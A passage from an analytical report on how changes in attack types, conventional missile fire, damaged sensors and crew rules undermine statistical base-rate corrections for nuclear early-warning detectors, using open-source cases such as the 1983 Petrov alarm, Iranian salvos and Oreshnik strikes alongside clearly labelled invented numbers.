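Let t be the type of attack and πₜ the probability that an attack is of type t, given that there is an attack. These probabilities make up the attack-type mix. The signature of "attack" is an average of the signatures of the types, weighted by the mix:

p(x|attack) = Σₜ πₜ p(x|t)

Label shift requires p(x|attack), the sum of πₜp(x|t) over attack types t, to stay the same. If the weights πₜ change, this sum generally changes even when every p(x|t) stays fixed, unless all the types look alike to the sensors. The same is true of the likelihood ratio p(x|attack)/p(x|harmless), which is the average of the ratios Lₜ = p(x|t)/p(x|harmless) for the separate types, weighted by πₜ.

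Suppose, with invented numbers, that attacks are either conspicuous or faint, and that the detector flags 99% of conspicuous attacks, 40% of faint ones and 1% of harmless events. In the source data, 95% of attacks are conspicuous, so the overall detection rate is 0.95 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.40, or 96%. If a crisis makes the adversary more likely to choose faint attacks, so that 70% of attacks are faint, the rate falls to 58%.

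The table shows how this affects the probability that an event is an attack when other evidence already puts that probability at 10%. "Silence" means the detector examines the event and does not flag it.

| Mix (conspicuous / faint) | Detection rate | Likelihood ratio of an alarm | Likelihood ratio of silence | Probability of attack after an alarm | Probability of attack after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
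| 95 / 5 | 96% | 96 | 0.04 | 91% | 0.4% |
| 70 / 30 | 81% | 81 | 0.19 | 90% | 2.1% |
| 30 / 70 | 58% | 58 | 0.43 | 87% | 4.5% |

An alarm means nearly the same thing under all three mixes, but the likelihood ratio of silence rises from 0.04 to 0.43, so a quiet detector gives the crew about ten times less reassurance. The detection rate falls by less than half, but the value of silence depends on the share of attacks that the detector misses, which rises from 4% to 42%. Even under the source mix, faint attacks account for 76% of the misses, although they are only 5% of attacks.

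The detector's probabilities are also wrong for single events. If an event's data are 200 times as probable under a faint attack as under a harmless event, and almost impossible under a conspicuous attack, its likelihood ratio for "attack" is 0.05 × 200 = 10 with the source mix and 140 with the crisis mix. At a base rate of one in a thousand, the posterior should be 12%, but a crew that corrected only the base rate would get 1%. For events that look like conspicuous attacks, the detector's probability is too high in the crisis. If the detector gives such an event a ratio of 891, the correct ratio under the crisis mix is about 281, which lowers the posterior from 47% to 22%.

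Black-box shift estimation would not reveal the problem. If attacks made up 10% of a stream with the crisis mix, the detector would flag 6.7% of events. The formula, which still uses a 96% detection rate, would then give an attack share of 6%. A stream with 6% attacks and the old mix would produce the same flag rate.

### Subgroups in fraud, medicine and product reviews

An ROC curve plots a classifier's detection rate against its false-positive rate, and people who use these curves often assume that both rates stay the same when a class becomes more common. In *On the Application of ROC Analysis to Predict Classification Performance*, Webb and Ting (2005) warned against relying on this assumption if a class contains subclasses whose shares of the class can change. In *A Response to Webb and Ting's On the Application of ROC Analysis*, Fawcett and Flach (2005) defended the assumption for problems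 in which the class causes the data, as an infection causes a fever.

But Fawcett and Flach conceded the point about subclasses, even for problems of that kind. In their example of mobile-phone fraud, legitimate customers include business users, teenagers and people who carry a phone only for emergencies, and fraudsters have subgroups of their own. If one subgroup grows faster than the others, the data typical of the whole class change, and the error rates may change with them. The class "attack" also contains subclasses, so an attack detector's error rates may change in the same way.

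Doctors call the same problem the spectrum effect. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) gives the example of a pregnancy test, which would seem more accurate when tested at an antenatal clinic than among the general public, because few women at the clinic are in the first days of pregnancy. The paper also cites a real case in which a positive exercise test for heart disease had a likelihood ratio of 3.8 in patients with high blood pressure and 17.0 in patients with lower blood pressure. In a review it cites of 23 meta-analyses, about a third found that a test's error rates varied with how common the disease was.

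An invented case in the same article shows how much this can matter to a single diagnosis. A doctor considers a test for bacterial infection, which 10% of the relevant patients have. One study, which compared hospital patients with clear infections to patients from an orthopedic clinic, found that the test detects 97% of infections and gives a correct negative for 97% of uninfected patients. At those rates, a positive result would mean a 78% chance of infection. A study of the general population found rates of 72% and 92%, which would lower the chance to 50% with the same 10% base rate. Developers who test a detector mainly on large, unmistakable simulated attacks risk overestimating its accuracy in the same way.

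The detection rate can change without changing how strongly an alarm indicates an attack, provided the false-positive rate changes by the same factor. In *A methodological framework to distinguish spectrum effects from spectrum biases*, Elie and Coste (2008) reserve the word "bias" for differences between subgroups that also alter the likelihood ratios. In the invented example, only the detection rate changes, so both likelihood ratios change.

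*Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) reports the most direct test of the correction methods. It used Amazon reviews, with favorable and unfavorable reviews as the two classes and books and electronics as hidden subclasses. In the training data, two-thirds of the favorable reviews were of books. The test sets differed only in the number of favorable book reviews, so the favorable share ranged from 25% to 75%. Methods that correct for label shift, including EM and the two-class form of black-box shift estimation, tended to do worse than when the mix of books and electronics within each class stayed fixed.

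Counting the classifier's decisions, by contrast, worked better than before only because two errors happened to partly cancel. Counting overestimated the share of favorable reviews when they were rare, but most of the remaining favorable reviews were of electronics, which the classifier recognized less often. The paper concludes that corrections can do harm when signatures change, and that no general method can reliably identify which kind of shift has occurred.

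### Giving each type its own class

The remedy in the same paper is to treat each subclass as its own class, which turns the problem back into ordinary label shift. Its example is a plankton survey that groups many species into a few broad categories. A bloom of one species changes how its category looks on average, but each species looks the same as before.

This means replacing the detector's "attack" class with two classes, "conspicuous attack" and "faint attack". The correction formula then applies unchanged. Suppose the source data contain 0.95% conspicuous attacks, 0.05% faint attacks and 99% harmless events. For the faint-looking event above, the detector assigns 9.2% to "faint attack" and 90.8% to "harmless". If the crisis base rates are 0.03% for conspicuous attacks and 0.07% for faint ones, the formula multiplies the faint-attack probability by 0.07/0.05 and the harmless probability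 by 99.9/99. Rescaling then gives the correct probability of attack, 12%.

The first of two conditions is that every type of attack must occur in the source data, just as Lipton and colleagues require of every class. The proportions do not matter, since the formula divides them out. Developers can therefore simulate as many faint attacks as conspicuous ones, and they have good reason to, because a detector trained on only 50 faint attacks will recognize them poorly.

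The other condition is that someone must supply a probability for each type of attack. These probabilities can't be estimated from the crisis stream, because it contains no attacks until one starts. Analysts who use Blum and Paté-Cornell's model already supply probabilities of the adversary's intentions and capabilities, and they could extend the model to cover which forces the adversary would use. This requires more estimates than a single probability of attack, and there is even less history to check them against. But a detector with only one attack class also depends on a mix of attack types, the one its developers happened to simulate. Separate classes at least make that assumption visible and let the crew change it.

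It is less clear how finely to divide the attack classes. A class of faint attacks would still mix launches from different places, on different paths and in different weather. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* notes that, in theory, enough subclasses could turn any change into label shift, and it avoids this by assuming a limited number of real subgroups. A practical rule would be to separate two types of attack only if they produce different sensor readings and the adversary could plausibly switch from one to the other. Esuli and colleagues' advice to limit EM to about five classes matters less here, because analysts supply the probabilities of the attack classes and EM would have to estimate only those of the harmless classes.

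A detector may not show that its list of types is incomplete. *Label-Space Mismatch Distorts Cross-Cohort Evaluation in Breast Cancer Molecular Subtyping* (2026) gives a medical example that uses a method descended from EM. One labeling standard could not represent a certain class of tumor. Neither the estimated class shares nor the detection procedures that the researchers tried revealed this, and they had to use the documentation of the patient group to correct it. For a warning center, the equivalent is intelligence about what weapons the adversary has.

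### New weapons and flight profiles

If a weapon is missing from the source data, the detector will score it as the known class it most resembles, which may be harmless.

Silence from the detector can only be so reassuring if an attack might use a weapon absent from the source data. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 20% chance that an attack would use such a weapon, and an 80% chance that it would follow the source mix. The detector might catch every attack with the new weapon or none of them, so the likelihood ratio of silence is between 0.03 and 0.23. More data on the known types would hardly narrow this range.

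The Amazon experiments include a similar case. When the classifier was trained on electronics reviews and tested on book reviews, EM's average error in the favorable share was 20 percentage points, although half the reviews in each set were favorable. When the two sets had the same mix of products, the error was 1.5 points. EM had counted a change in the products reviewed as a change in the share of favorable reviews. On the book reviews, averaging the classifier's probabilities without correction gave an error of 6.5 points. This test is harsher than a new weapon would be, because both favorable and unfavorable reviews changed, whereas a new weapon would change only the signature of an attack.

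Smaller changes do less damage. In the same experiments, when the mix of products and the favorable share both changed moderately, EM was still much more accurate than the uncorrected average. *RLSbench* (2023), a large comparison of methods for when base rates change and signatures also change somewhat, reports consistent gains from label-shift adjustments. It adds that the accuracy of the estimated base rates depends on how the signatures change, and that nobody has yet worked out this relationship mathematically. A developer therefore cannot tell in advance whether a new weapon is similar enough to the old ones for the correction to help.

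Open studies of missile flight give a general idea of which features change. The most useful comparison is in *Modeling the Performance of Hypersonic Boost-Glide Missiles* (Tracy and Wright, 2021). A boost-glide missile uses a rocket to accelerate a vehicle that then glides through the upper atmosphere and can maneuver on the way. Tracy and Wright simulated a glider based on an American test vehicle and compared it with a ballistic warhead of the same mass on the same rocket. They simulated the warhead on both the usual high arc, which needs the least energy, and a much flatter path called a depressed trajectory.

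The table combines their results with general facts about submarines and aircraft. The usual arc of a land-based missile is the standard for comparison.

| Type of attack | What stays the same | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Depressed trajectory | Large rocket, with a bright exhaust plume at launch | Much lower peak and a shorter flight |
| Boost-glide missile | Large rocket, with a bright exhaust plume at launch | Long, low flight with maneuvers; the vehicle is hot during the glide |
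| Submarine-launched ballistic missile | Large rocket, with a bright exhaust plume at launch | Launch point at sea, possibly much closer to the target |
| Cruise missile or bomber | Little | Weak infrared signal and no ballistic path |

A glider flies low, so the curve of the Earth hides it from ground radars until it is much closer than a ballistic warhead would be when they detected it. But air friction heats the glider's surface to well over 1,000 kelvin, while a ballistic warhead in space is usually below 300. Tracy and Wright calculate that existing infrared satellites could see the glider for most of its flight.

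That calculation is in dispute. Candler and Leyva (2022), in *Computational Fluid Dynamics Analysis of the Infrared Emission*, redid it with a more detailed airflow simulation and describe several inconsistencies in its assumptions. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Why Hypersonic Missiles’ Greatest Strength Also Makes Them Vulnerable* cites the analyst Dahlgren, who writes that the infrared signal of hypersonic weapons diminishes after the boost phase. Developers adding simulated gliders to the source data would have to choose between models of the glide, and calibrating on those same simulations would not reveal a bad choice.

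There is much less doubt that satellites will detect the launch. Tracy and Wright expect them to because gliders need rockets like those of intercontinental missiles, and Dahlgren agrees that infrared sensors work well on large launch plumes. In a later paper, Wright and Tracy explain that hypersonic cruise missiles, which use engines to maintain their speed, also launch on rocket boosters.

Richter and Tom's study of Chinese early warning, *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, notes that ordinary cruise missiles and bombers give off weak infrared signals and do not follow predictable ballistic paths. This makes it harder to confirm an attack with two physically different kinds of sensor.

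A crew that waits for such confirmation has to consider which type of attack may be under way. If a satellite reports a launch and the radars detect nothing at the expected time, the missing detection is strong evidence against an ordinary ballistic attack but weaker evidence against an attack with gliders. Its likelihood ratio therefore depends on the mix of attack types, as it did for the invented detector.

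### Attacks on the sensors

An adversary might also attack the warning system, and the US Space Force is planning for this. Sodders, in *Space System Command Celebrates Five Year Anniversary*, reports that the satellites due to supplement SBIRS can detect "faster and dimmer missiles" and have features to address threats to the satellites. The first was ready for launch in January 2026.

Losing a sensor changes the signatures of all the classes, including the harmless ones, so dividing "attack" into types is not enough. A sensor that is not working sends no detections whether or not there is an attack, so the lack of detections has a likelihood ratio of 1. If the software recorded the missing data as "nothing detected" and applied the usual ratio of 0.04, it would understate the odds of attack by a factor of 25.

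Losing a satellite may itself be evidence of an attack. Suppose a satellite fails by accident on one day in 1,000, and an adversary would disable it at the start of one attack in ten. Its failure then multiplies the odds of an attack that day by about 100. Both rates are invented, and the adversary's could only come from judgment.

Developers can prepare for a sensor that clearly stops reporting by removing its data from recorded and simulated events, retraining the detector on what is left, and measuring the detector's error rates again. It is harder to prepare for a sensor that keeps reporting but is no longer accurate, because its errors could take many forms and the archive may contain no examples of them.

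### What physics keeps constant

The best argument for stable signatures is that physics limits how much the designer of a long-range missile can change the launch. In Tracy and Wright's simulations, the rocket must accelerate a one-metric-ton payload to about seven kilometers per second. To do this within minutes, it must burn a great deal of propellant, which produces hot, bright exhaust. That is true whether the payload is a warhead or a glider, and whether the rocket starts from a silo or a submarine. Even much smaller missiles are visible. Tracy and Wright note that the Defense Support Program satellites routinely detected Iraqi Scud launches in the Gulf War of 1990–1991.

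The claim "a large missile was launched here" should therefore carry over from peacetime to a crisis, and from old weapons to many new ones, much better than "this is a nuclear attack". To see why, let e be a physical event, such as the launch of one large missile from a certain place. Then

p(x|attack) = Σₑ p(x|e) P(e|attack)

The first factor describes how the event appears in the sensor data. Physics and sensor design determine it, and developers can check it against test launches. The second factor is the probability that an attack would take this form, which depends on the adversary's plans.

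If the sensors identify the event beyond doubt, p(x|e) cancels from the likelihood ratio, which becomes

P(e|attack) / P(e|harmless)

Neither term depends on the quality of the sensors. With perfect sensors, a crew would know exactly what had been launched but would still have to judge how often attacks begin that way and how often harmless activities do. Space launches and missile tests also use large rockets, and some missiles can carry either nuclear or conventional warheads.

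A detector could reflect this division by reporting only the probability of each kind of physical event. Analysts would then supply the two remaining terms and could revise them during the crisis without changing the detector. The argument does not cover damaged sensors, or cruise missiles and bombers, which need no large rocket.

### The expected size of an attack in 1983

On the night of September 26, 1983, Soviet warning satellites reported a missile launch from the United States and, a few minutes later, several more. According to *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025), a computer program raised the alarm, which went automatically to the command center of the early-warning army and apparently on to the General Staff. The crew found no fault in the equipment or software but saw no launches in the satellite's visual picture. The duty officer, Stanislav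 Petrov, reported the alarm as false. An investigation reportedly found that the software had misread the signal in difficult lighting.

Petrov said three other considerations influenced his judgment. He thought a surprise attack was unlikely despite the tension of that autumn, which is a judgment about the base rate. He knew the system, in service for less than a year, was unreliable, which concerns the false-positive rate. He also believed a real American attack would involve far more than a few missiles, which is a belief about the mix of attack types.

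To illustrate with invented numbers how much such a belief can matter, suppose 1% of American attacks would have begun with only a few missiles, while half of the system's false alarms showed only a few. Seeing only a few missiles then has a likelihood ratio of 0.02, which divides the odds of attack by 50. If the United States had been prepared to start with a limited strike, so that 30% of attacks would have begun this way, the same satellite data would have had a ratio of 0.6 and offered little reassurance.

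The reasoning also depends on what false alarms look like. Podvig describes an incident in January 1978, when the commander of a Soviet radar site ran the computer in training mode for a visiting official without telling headquarters. The training data showed a missile attack from China, and the alarm reached every higher command center. The army canceled it about seven minutes before the supposed impact. Exercises tend to simulate the attack the military expects, so an officer who trusted an alarm because it showed an attack of the expected size could mistake an exercise for a real attack.

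Podvig doubts that Petrov alone prevented a nuclear war. He argues that other officers would probably have recognized the alarm as false and that there is no evidence the General Staff considered acting on it. The case is still good evidence of how a warning officer reasons, although it rests largely on Petrov's own later account.

Developers who simulated only massive attacks would build Petrov's expectation that an attack would be massive into the detector. It would give low scores to small launches, and its users would not see the assumption behind those scores. The Soviet system reported size separately, with alarm levels such as "a single target", "a group of targets" and "a massive launch". Using these levels as separate classes would let analysts assign each its own probability and change it when the adversary's plans appeared to change.

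The definition of an attack can also change. Russia's published 2020 nuclear doctrine listed reliable data on a ballistic missile launch against Russia or its allies among the conditions for using nuclear weapons. Podvig notes that the 2024 version adds data on a "massive launch (take-off) of air and space attack means", which appears to include aircraft. He cautions that such statements may serve mainly to keep an attacker uncertain. But if a warning center did widen its definition in this way, "attack" would include events that a detector trained on missiles would classify as harmless. In the Amazon experiments, moving the boundary between favorable and unfavorable reviews made every method less accurate, and according to the paper, no known estimation method is designed for such a change. The developers would have to relabel the source data and retrain the detector.

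## How harmless events and the warning system itself change in a crisis

Harmless events can change in a crisis as much as attacks do. "Harmless" here means anything other than a nuclear attack, including conventional missiles that kill people. War adds many such missiles to the events the detector must classify, and it also changes the sensors and the rules that crews follow. Any of these changes can raise the share of harmless events that the detector flags, and black-box shift estimation (BBSE) then counts the extra false alarms as attacks. If that share rises from 1% to 3%, BBSE estimates that 2.1% of events are attacks even if there are none.

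### Conventional missile fire

Iran made no known ballistic missile attacks from its own territory in 2023. *Iranian ballistic missile operations* (FDD's Long War Journal, 2026), which draws on open sources, lists at least 15 between January 2024 and June 2026. The table shows the four largest. The last column is based on the assumption that each missile appears as one event and that other events continue at 214 a day, the rate implied by the Space Force's 2023 figure.

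| Dates | Ballistic missiles launched | Average per day | Share of all events |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 13–14, 2024 | about 120 | 60 | 22% |
| October 1, 2024 | about 180–200 | 190 | 47% |
| June 13–24, 2025 | about 550–570 | 47 | 18% |
| February 28–April 8, 2026 | about 1,400 or more | 35 | 14% |

Launches began at a much higher rate than the 2026 average. *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, counts more than 500 reported ballistic missile launches by the fourth day, which is about 125 a day, or 37% of the stream. The United Arab Emirates alone detected 137 on the first day, according to Binnie (2026), in *Iran conflict 2026*.

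US warning crews tracked these salvos with satellites and radars. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First Warning* explains that missiles had typically been launched one at a time, but crews have seen growing numbers of launches at once since January 2020, when Iran fired more than a dozen missiles at US forces in Iraq. In April 2026, the head of US Space Command said its systems detected Iranian launches and passed the information to forces in the field in real time (Combs, 2026, *No one can hear you screen*).

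An official estimate also suggests that real launches have become much more common. *A Changing of the Guard for Missile Warning Guardians* (Grim, 2025) quotes a Space Force general as saying that the missile-warning unit tracked thousands of launches in two years. Even 2,000 would be about 83 a month, while the Space Force's 2023 figures, with 1,200 false alarms for every real event, imply only about five a month. The two sets of figures may count different things, but if they are comparable, real launches became at least 15 times as common.

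Russia's strikes on Ukraine have a different mix of weapons. *Russian attacks kill 12, injure 82 across Ukraine over past day* (Rannou, 2026) reports that on the night of November 20, 2026, Russia launched 84 cruise missiles, 404 drones, and ballistic missiles whose number Ukraine did not disclose. Drones and cruise missiles have weak infrared signals, so satellites may miss many of them, and a detector would probably give the rest low scores. More drones would then lower the share of harmless events that the detector flags, and more ballistic missiles would raise it.

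### False alarms counted as attacks

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a detector flags 95% of attacks, 25% of conventional launches and 0.5% of all other harmless events. In peacetime, conventional launches make up 2% of harmless events, so the overall false-positive rate is about 1%. A regional war raises their share to 10%, which is still lower than in any row of the table above, and the false-positive rate rises to about 3%.

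If there are no attacks, the detector flags 3% of the crisis stream. The two-class formula still uses the peacetime rate of 1%, so it gives

estimated attack share = (0.03 − 0.01)/(0.95 − 0.01) = 2.1%

A base rate of 2.1% means prior odds of about 0.0217. An alarm with a likelihood ratio of 891 raises those odds to about 19 to 1, so the crew sees a 95% probability of attack.

The likelihood ratio is also out of date. If nearly all the harmless events that resemble this alarm are conventional launches, a harmless event is now five times as likely to produce data like these, and the ratio falls from 891 to about 178. With a true base rate of one in a million, the correct posterior probability of an attack is about 0.02%.

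Neither collecting more events nor using the confidence ranges of Li, Han and Ma helps. If the detector flags 30 of 1,000 events and the developers know the peacetime error rates exactly, the 95% range for the attack share is 1.1% to 3.5%, and the probability that an alarm is a real attack is between 91% and 97%. Both ranges exclude the true values because the 95% guarantee holds only if the signatures have not changed, and more events would narrow the ranges around the wrong values.

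Much smaller changes also matter. A rise in the false-positive rate from 1% to 1.1% has the same effect as the single extra false alarm in the earlier example, and makes the posterior probability of an attack, given an alarm, 49%.

The error can also hide attacks. Suppose countries postpone their test launches during a crisis to avoid misunderstandings, and the false-positive rate falls to 0.5%. If 0.5% of events are attacks, the detector flags slightly less than 1% of events, and BBSE estimates that none of them are attacks.

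### A separate class for conventional launches

BBSE avoids this mistake if the detector treats conventional launches as a separate class. The "attack" column in the following invented confusion matrix has the same rates as before.

| True class | Output: attack | Output: conventional launch | Output: other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 95% | 4% | 1% |
| Conventional launch | 25% | 70% | 5% |
| Other harmless event | 0.5% | 0.5% | 99% |

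A stream with 10% conventional launches and no attacks produces 3.0% "attack" outputs and 7.5% "conventional launch" outputs. A stream with 2.1% attacks and 2% conventional launches also produces 3.0% "attack" outputs, but only 2.0% "conventional launch" outputs. The two-class detector's outputs cannot distinguish these streams because the "attack" rate is the same in both. With three classes, BBSE recovers the correct class shares in each stream, apart from sampling error.

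With 1,000 events, the standard error of the attack share is still large, at about 0.7 percentage points, so the crew needs an attack base rate from outside the stream. The main benefit is an accurate estimate of the share of conventional launches.

The data for such a class exist. CSIS's *Space-based Infrared System (SBIRS)* says that the satellites can identify a missile's type, and that a US intelligence center keeps a catalog of the infrared signatures of missiles and aircraft. Agahi suggests that AI could compare a suspected launch with known signatures.

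The "conventional launch" class is itself a mixture, and its signature can change. US officials said that about half of Iran's missiles failed in April 2024. Arms Control Wonk's *Ninety Percent Of The Time, The Missile Works Every Time* estimates a failure rate of about 10% for the October salvo and attributes the improvement to newer solid-fuel missiles. The US counted about 200 missiles in October and Israel about 180, probably because infrared satellites detected every launch while Israel's radars detected only the missiles that survived the first part of their flight. Videos of 45 or 46 of the launches show four failures, which fits that explanation.

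This matters to a crew that waits for radar to confirm a satellite detection. Suppose radar would miss 5% of nuclear missiles, an invented figure, and every conventional missile that failed early. At the April failure rate, a missing radar track has a likelihood ratio of 0.05/0.5, or 0.1, so it divides the odds of attack by ten. At the October rate, the ratio is 0.5, so a missing track only halves the odds, although both salvos were conventional and came from the same country. Separate classes for older and newer missiles would help, provided the developers had examples of each.

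### Nuclear-capable missiles with conventional warheads

No division into classes can help when the same missile can carry a nuclear or a conventional warhead, as Russia's intermediate-range Oreshnik can. Mukhina (2026) reports in *Russia has fired its Oreshnik with six warheads at Ukraine three times* that Russia had fired it at Ukraine three times by September 2026. According to Hürriyet Daily News (2026), none of the three missiles carried a nuclear payload.

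According to CSIS's *Oreshnik*, the missile is probably a modified version of the RS-26, an intercontinental missile that Russia stopped developing in 2018. Ukrainian officials initially identified the weapon used in the first strike, on Dnipro in November 2024, as an intercontinental missile. It probably flew on an unusually high path, since it reportedly took 15 minutes to cover about 800 kilometers.

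Neither the launch site nor the other weapons in the air help much in classifying a launch. The missile that struck Dnipro came from Kapustin Yar, a test range, and so did the one that struck Bila Tserkva in May 2026, according to *Russia confirms Oreshnik use in massive missile and drone attack on Ukraine* (Chomsky, 2026). Russia fired the second Oreshnik in January 2026 along with 13 other ballistic missiles, 22 cruise missiles and 242 drones, and the third was one of 90 missiles fired in a single night.

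An infrared sensor detects the rocket's exhaust, which does not depend on what is inside the warhead. "Nuclear Oreshnik" and "conventional Oreshnik" would therefore have identical rows in the confusion matrix, so the matrix would have no inverse. The crew has to compare how often Russia would open a nuclear attack with such a launch and how often it fires one for other reasons.

The record of conventional Oreshnik strikes gives some evidence of the second rate, how often conventional launches occur. There were three between November 2024 and September 2026, or about one every 220 days. If we assume, purely for illustration, a 1 in 100,000 chance each day of a nuclear attack that begins with a single Oreshnik, the odds that the next launch is nuclear are about 0.0022, or a probability of 0.2%. Under the same assumption, analysts who expected only one conventional launch every ten years before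 the first strike would have put the probability at 3.5%.

Satellites may have seen more launches than there were strikes. UNITED24 Media (2026) cites an estimate by the firm Dallas Analytics that includes a failed Oreshnik, which fell in Russian-occupied Donetsk on the day of the third strike. Each harmless launch lowers the estimated probability that the next one is nuclear. This gives an attacker a reason to start with a missile that crews have seen before, so the attack side of the ratio could rise along with the harmless side.

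Advance notice is more informative than the infrared data here. A 1988 agreement requires at least 24 hours' notice of certain ballistic missile launches. TWZ's *Russia’s Oreshnik Intermediate Range Ballistic Missile Used In Large-Scale Attack On Ukraine* (2026) reports that Russia notified the United States before the first Oreshnik strike, and quotes Podvig's view that it apparently did so again before the second. Suppose, using invented rates, that Russia would give notice of 95% of conventional launches and, as a deception, of 10% of nuclear attacks. Notice would then divide the odds of a nuclear attack by 9.5, and its absence would multiply them by 18. A detector trained only on sensor data would not use this information.

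### Exercises and dispersal

Countries also practice launches during a crisis. Signs of preparation are evidence of a launch, but they become weaker evidence as drills become more common. Before Russia's third Oreshnik strike on Ukraine, in May 2026, President Zelensky said that Ukrainian intelligence was monitoring preparations, and the missile came the next day, according to the Washington Examiner's *Russia attacks Ukraine with nuclear-capable missile for the third time* (2026). In June, amid reports of Russian launch drills, Ukraine's air force warned that Russia might fire an Oreshnik that Friday, according to Orlova's *Russia May Launch Oreshnik Missile at Ukraine on Friday, Air Force Warns* (2026), but no further Oreshnik strike had occurred by September.

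If a country disperses its missiles to new sites, a detector that uses launch location would have to score launches from places with no history of them. In December 2025, Russia deployed Oreshnik missiles to eastern Belarus, probably to a former airbase. CSIS expects that the ten missiles President Lukashenko has promised would need additional sites.

A detector that also uses satellite imagery, as the Pentagon's new project would, could detect launchers leaving their bases before any launch. Suppose an adversary disperses its launchers on half the days before an attack and on one ordinary day in 1,000, which gives dispersal a likelihood ratio of 500. In a crisis, the adversary may disperse them only because it fears being attacked. If it does so on 90% of days before an attack and on 25% of other days, the ratio is only 3.6. A detector trained on the peacetime ratio would overstate the evidence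 by a factor of about 140. These numbers are also invented, but the direction of the error is predictable, because launchers are safer from attack when they move.

Warning crews' own exercises are another possible source of false alarms. The BBC's *'Sparring in space'* describes a drill at Buckley Space Force Base in which the crew called out "Launch Iran". After the April 2024 attack, crews built new simulations from its data. If simulation data reached the live system, as happened at NORAD in 1979, they could cause a false alarm.

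### Retasked, damaged and jammed sensors

The data could change even if every event looked the same from space as before, because operators could point the sensors differently. The SBIRS satellites carry scanning sensors that cover wide areas and staring sensors that can watch one area closely, and operators can direct the two independently. If operators point the staring sensors at a war zone, the data will include faint events there that the satellites would otherwise have missed. The recorded harmless events will then have a different mix of brightness and location from those in the archive.

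The number of recorded events also depends on how the military uses the system. CSIS reports that the US Air Force tracked 8,000 infrared events in 2014 and more than 7,000 between January and August 2015, a monthly rate about 30% higher. It links the increase to wider use of the satellites for purposes other than missile warning.

Iran's attacks in 2026 also damaged sensors. One hit the early-warning radar at Al Udeid in Qatar, whose three faces together cover every direction out to 5,000 kilometers. The Aviationist (2026) describes evidence of damage to one face but could not establish whether the radar still worked. Iran also targeted several smaller missile-tracking radars. A Washington Post analysis of satellite images, carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), found damage to at least 228 structures or pieces of equipment at US military sites in the region, including important radar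 and communications equipment.

Partial damage is hard to correct for because the developers must know what the damage did before they can choose the right correction. Suppose a detector flags an attack only when radar confirms it, one of the radar's three faces stops working, and attacks are equally likely to arrive through each face's sector. The detection rate falls from 95% to 63%, and BBSE underestimates a large attack share by about a third. If the damaged face keeps sending poor data, the false-positive rate may rise instead, and BBSE may indicate attacks that are not happening.

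Jamming adds to the uncertainty. Combs reports that US Space Command saw persistent jamming of GPS and satellite communications. A working radar whose reports arrive late or never will look to the warning center like a radar that detected nothing. Agahi describes another use of AI, software that searches sensor readings for signs of malfunction. It might catch some of these faults, but it would have to distinguish them from the unusual readings that a war produces.

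During a conventional war, the loss of a sensor is also weaker evidence of a nuclear attack. In the earlier example, the loss of a satellite that rarely failed by accident multiplied the odds of attack by about 100. If conventional strikes put a radar out of action on one day in 20, and an adversary would still disable it at the start of one nuclear attack in ten, its loss only doubles the odds.

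Attacks by third parties can damage a country's warning system during a crisis. In May 2024, Ukrainian drones struck Russian early-warning radar sites at Armavir and Orsk and damaged at least one radar. *Ukraine Strikes Russian Early-Warning Radars* (Liang, 2024) reports that US officials feared Russia would interpret the strikes as an attempt to weaken its nuclear warning system. Barrett and colleagues cite an account of Russian doctrine in which an attack on key parts of that system during a crisis could lead Russia to consider a first strike.

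### Different rules for crews

Crews may also change their rule for deciding that an attack is under way. In Blair's account, which Barrett and colleagues use in their model of accidental nuclear war, strategic intelligence would already have counted as one positive indication in a crisis, so a positive indication from one sensor system would have been enough for high confidence.

A sensor presumed lost to hostile action would also have counted as a positive indication, because NORAD worried that sabotage or jamming might have caused an unexplained outage. Together, the two rules mean that a broken sensor could have produced a high-confidence warning without any sensor detecting a missile. Barrett and colleagues therefore treat an unresolved missile display conference as equivalent to a threat assessment conference during a crisis, but not in peacetime.

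An example with invented numbers shows the effect on BBSE. A satellite system and a radar system each flag 97.5% of attacks and 10% of harmless events, and their errors are independent.

| Rule for declaring an attack | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Attack share BBSE reports when there are no attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both systems must flag the event | 95% | 1% | 0% |
| Either system is enough | 99.9% | 19% | 19% |

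The last column uses the confusion matrix for the stricter rule, because the developers measured that one in peacetime. Neither the events in the sky nor the sensors have changed, yet BBSE estimates that nearly a fifth of events are attacks, which gives the alarm with a likelihood ratio of 891 a posterior of 99.5%. A confusion matrix is valid only for the rule and sensors with which it was measured.

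A program that scored the raw sensor data by a fixed rule would avoid this error. The error arises when crews make the decisions, or when the program receives only the events that crews pass on.

It can be hard to tell whether a crisis rule will raise or lower error rates. Barrett and colleagues cite an account of Russian practice in which satellites may matter less once forces are on high alert, and the system can send an attack signal based on radar data alone. Relying on radar alone should produce more false alarms, but the radars may also have to meet stricter criteria and track objects for longer, which should produce fewer.

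Blair's account concerns the Cold War, and current US rules for a nuclear crisis are not public. But there is recent evidence that crews adapt their procedures to large conventional attacks. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *‘Even Better’* describes the changes made between the Iranian salvos of April and October 2024. The center that distributes warnings shortened its reporting scripts because crews had no time to follow the full version during a barrage. It also removed bottlenecks so that people and data systems could record far more events, and the Space Force updated its software. A senior member of the warning unit told the magazine that crews track a missile the same way however many there are.

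A change in record-keeping alone can make it look as if attacks have occurred. Suppose the detector flags ten of 1,000 harmless events, and a crew under pressure records all ten but only a third of the other 990. The record then contains 340 events, of which 2.9% are flagged. The BBSE estimate of the attack share is then 2.1%, the same false result as when the false-positive rate tripled.

Developers can prepare for some of these changes by keeping the raw sensor data from past events, applying the crisis rule to it, and measuring a second confusion matrix in advance. With the rates for the looser rule, 99.9% and 19%, BBSE again estimates zero attacks. But this works only if the rule is written down and crews follow it. Archived data also can't provide the error rates of a radar that a missile damaged the day before.

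## Testing whether signatures have changed

Before correcting anything, a warning center would want to know whether the signatures had changed. Statistical tests can show, without labels, that the crisis stream differs from the peacetime one, and sometimes that no change in base rates could explain the difference. But the crisis stream contains no attacks to compare with the simulated ones, so the tests can't show that a real attack would still look like the simulations.

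### Comparing outputs before and after

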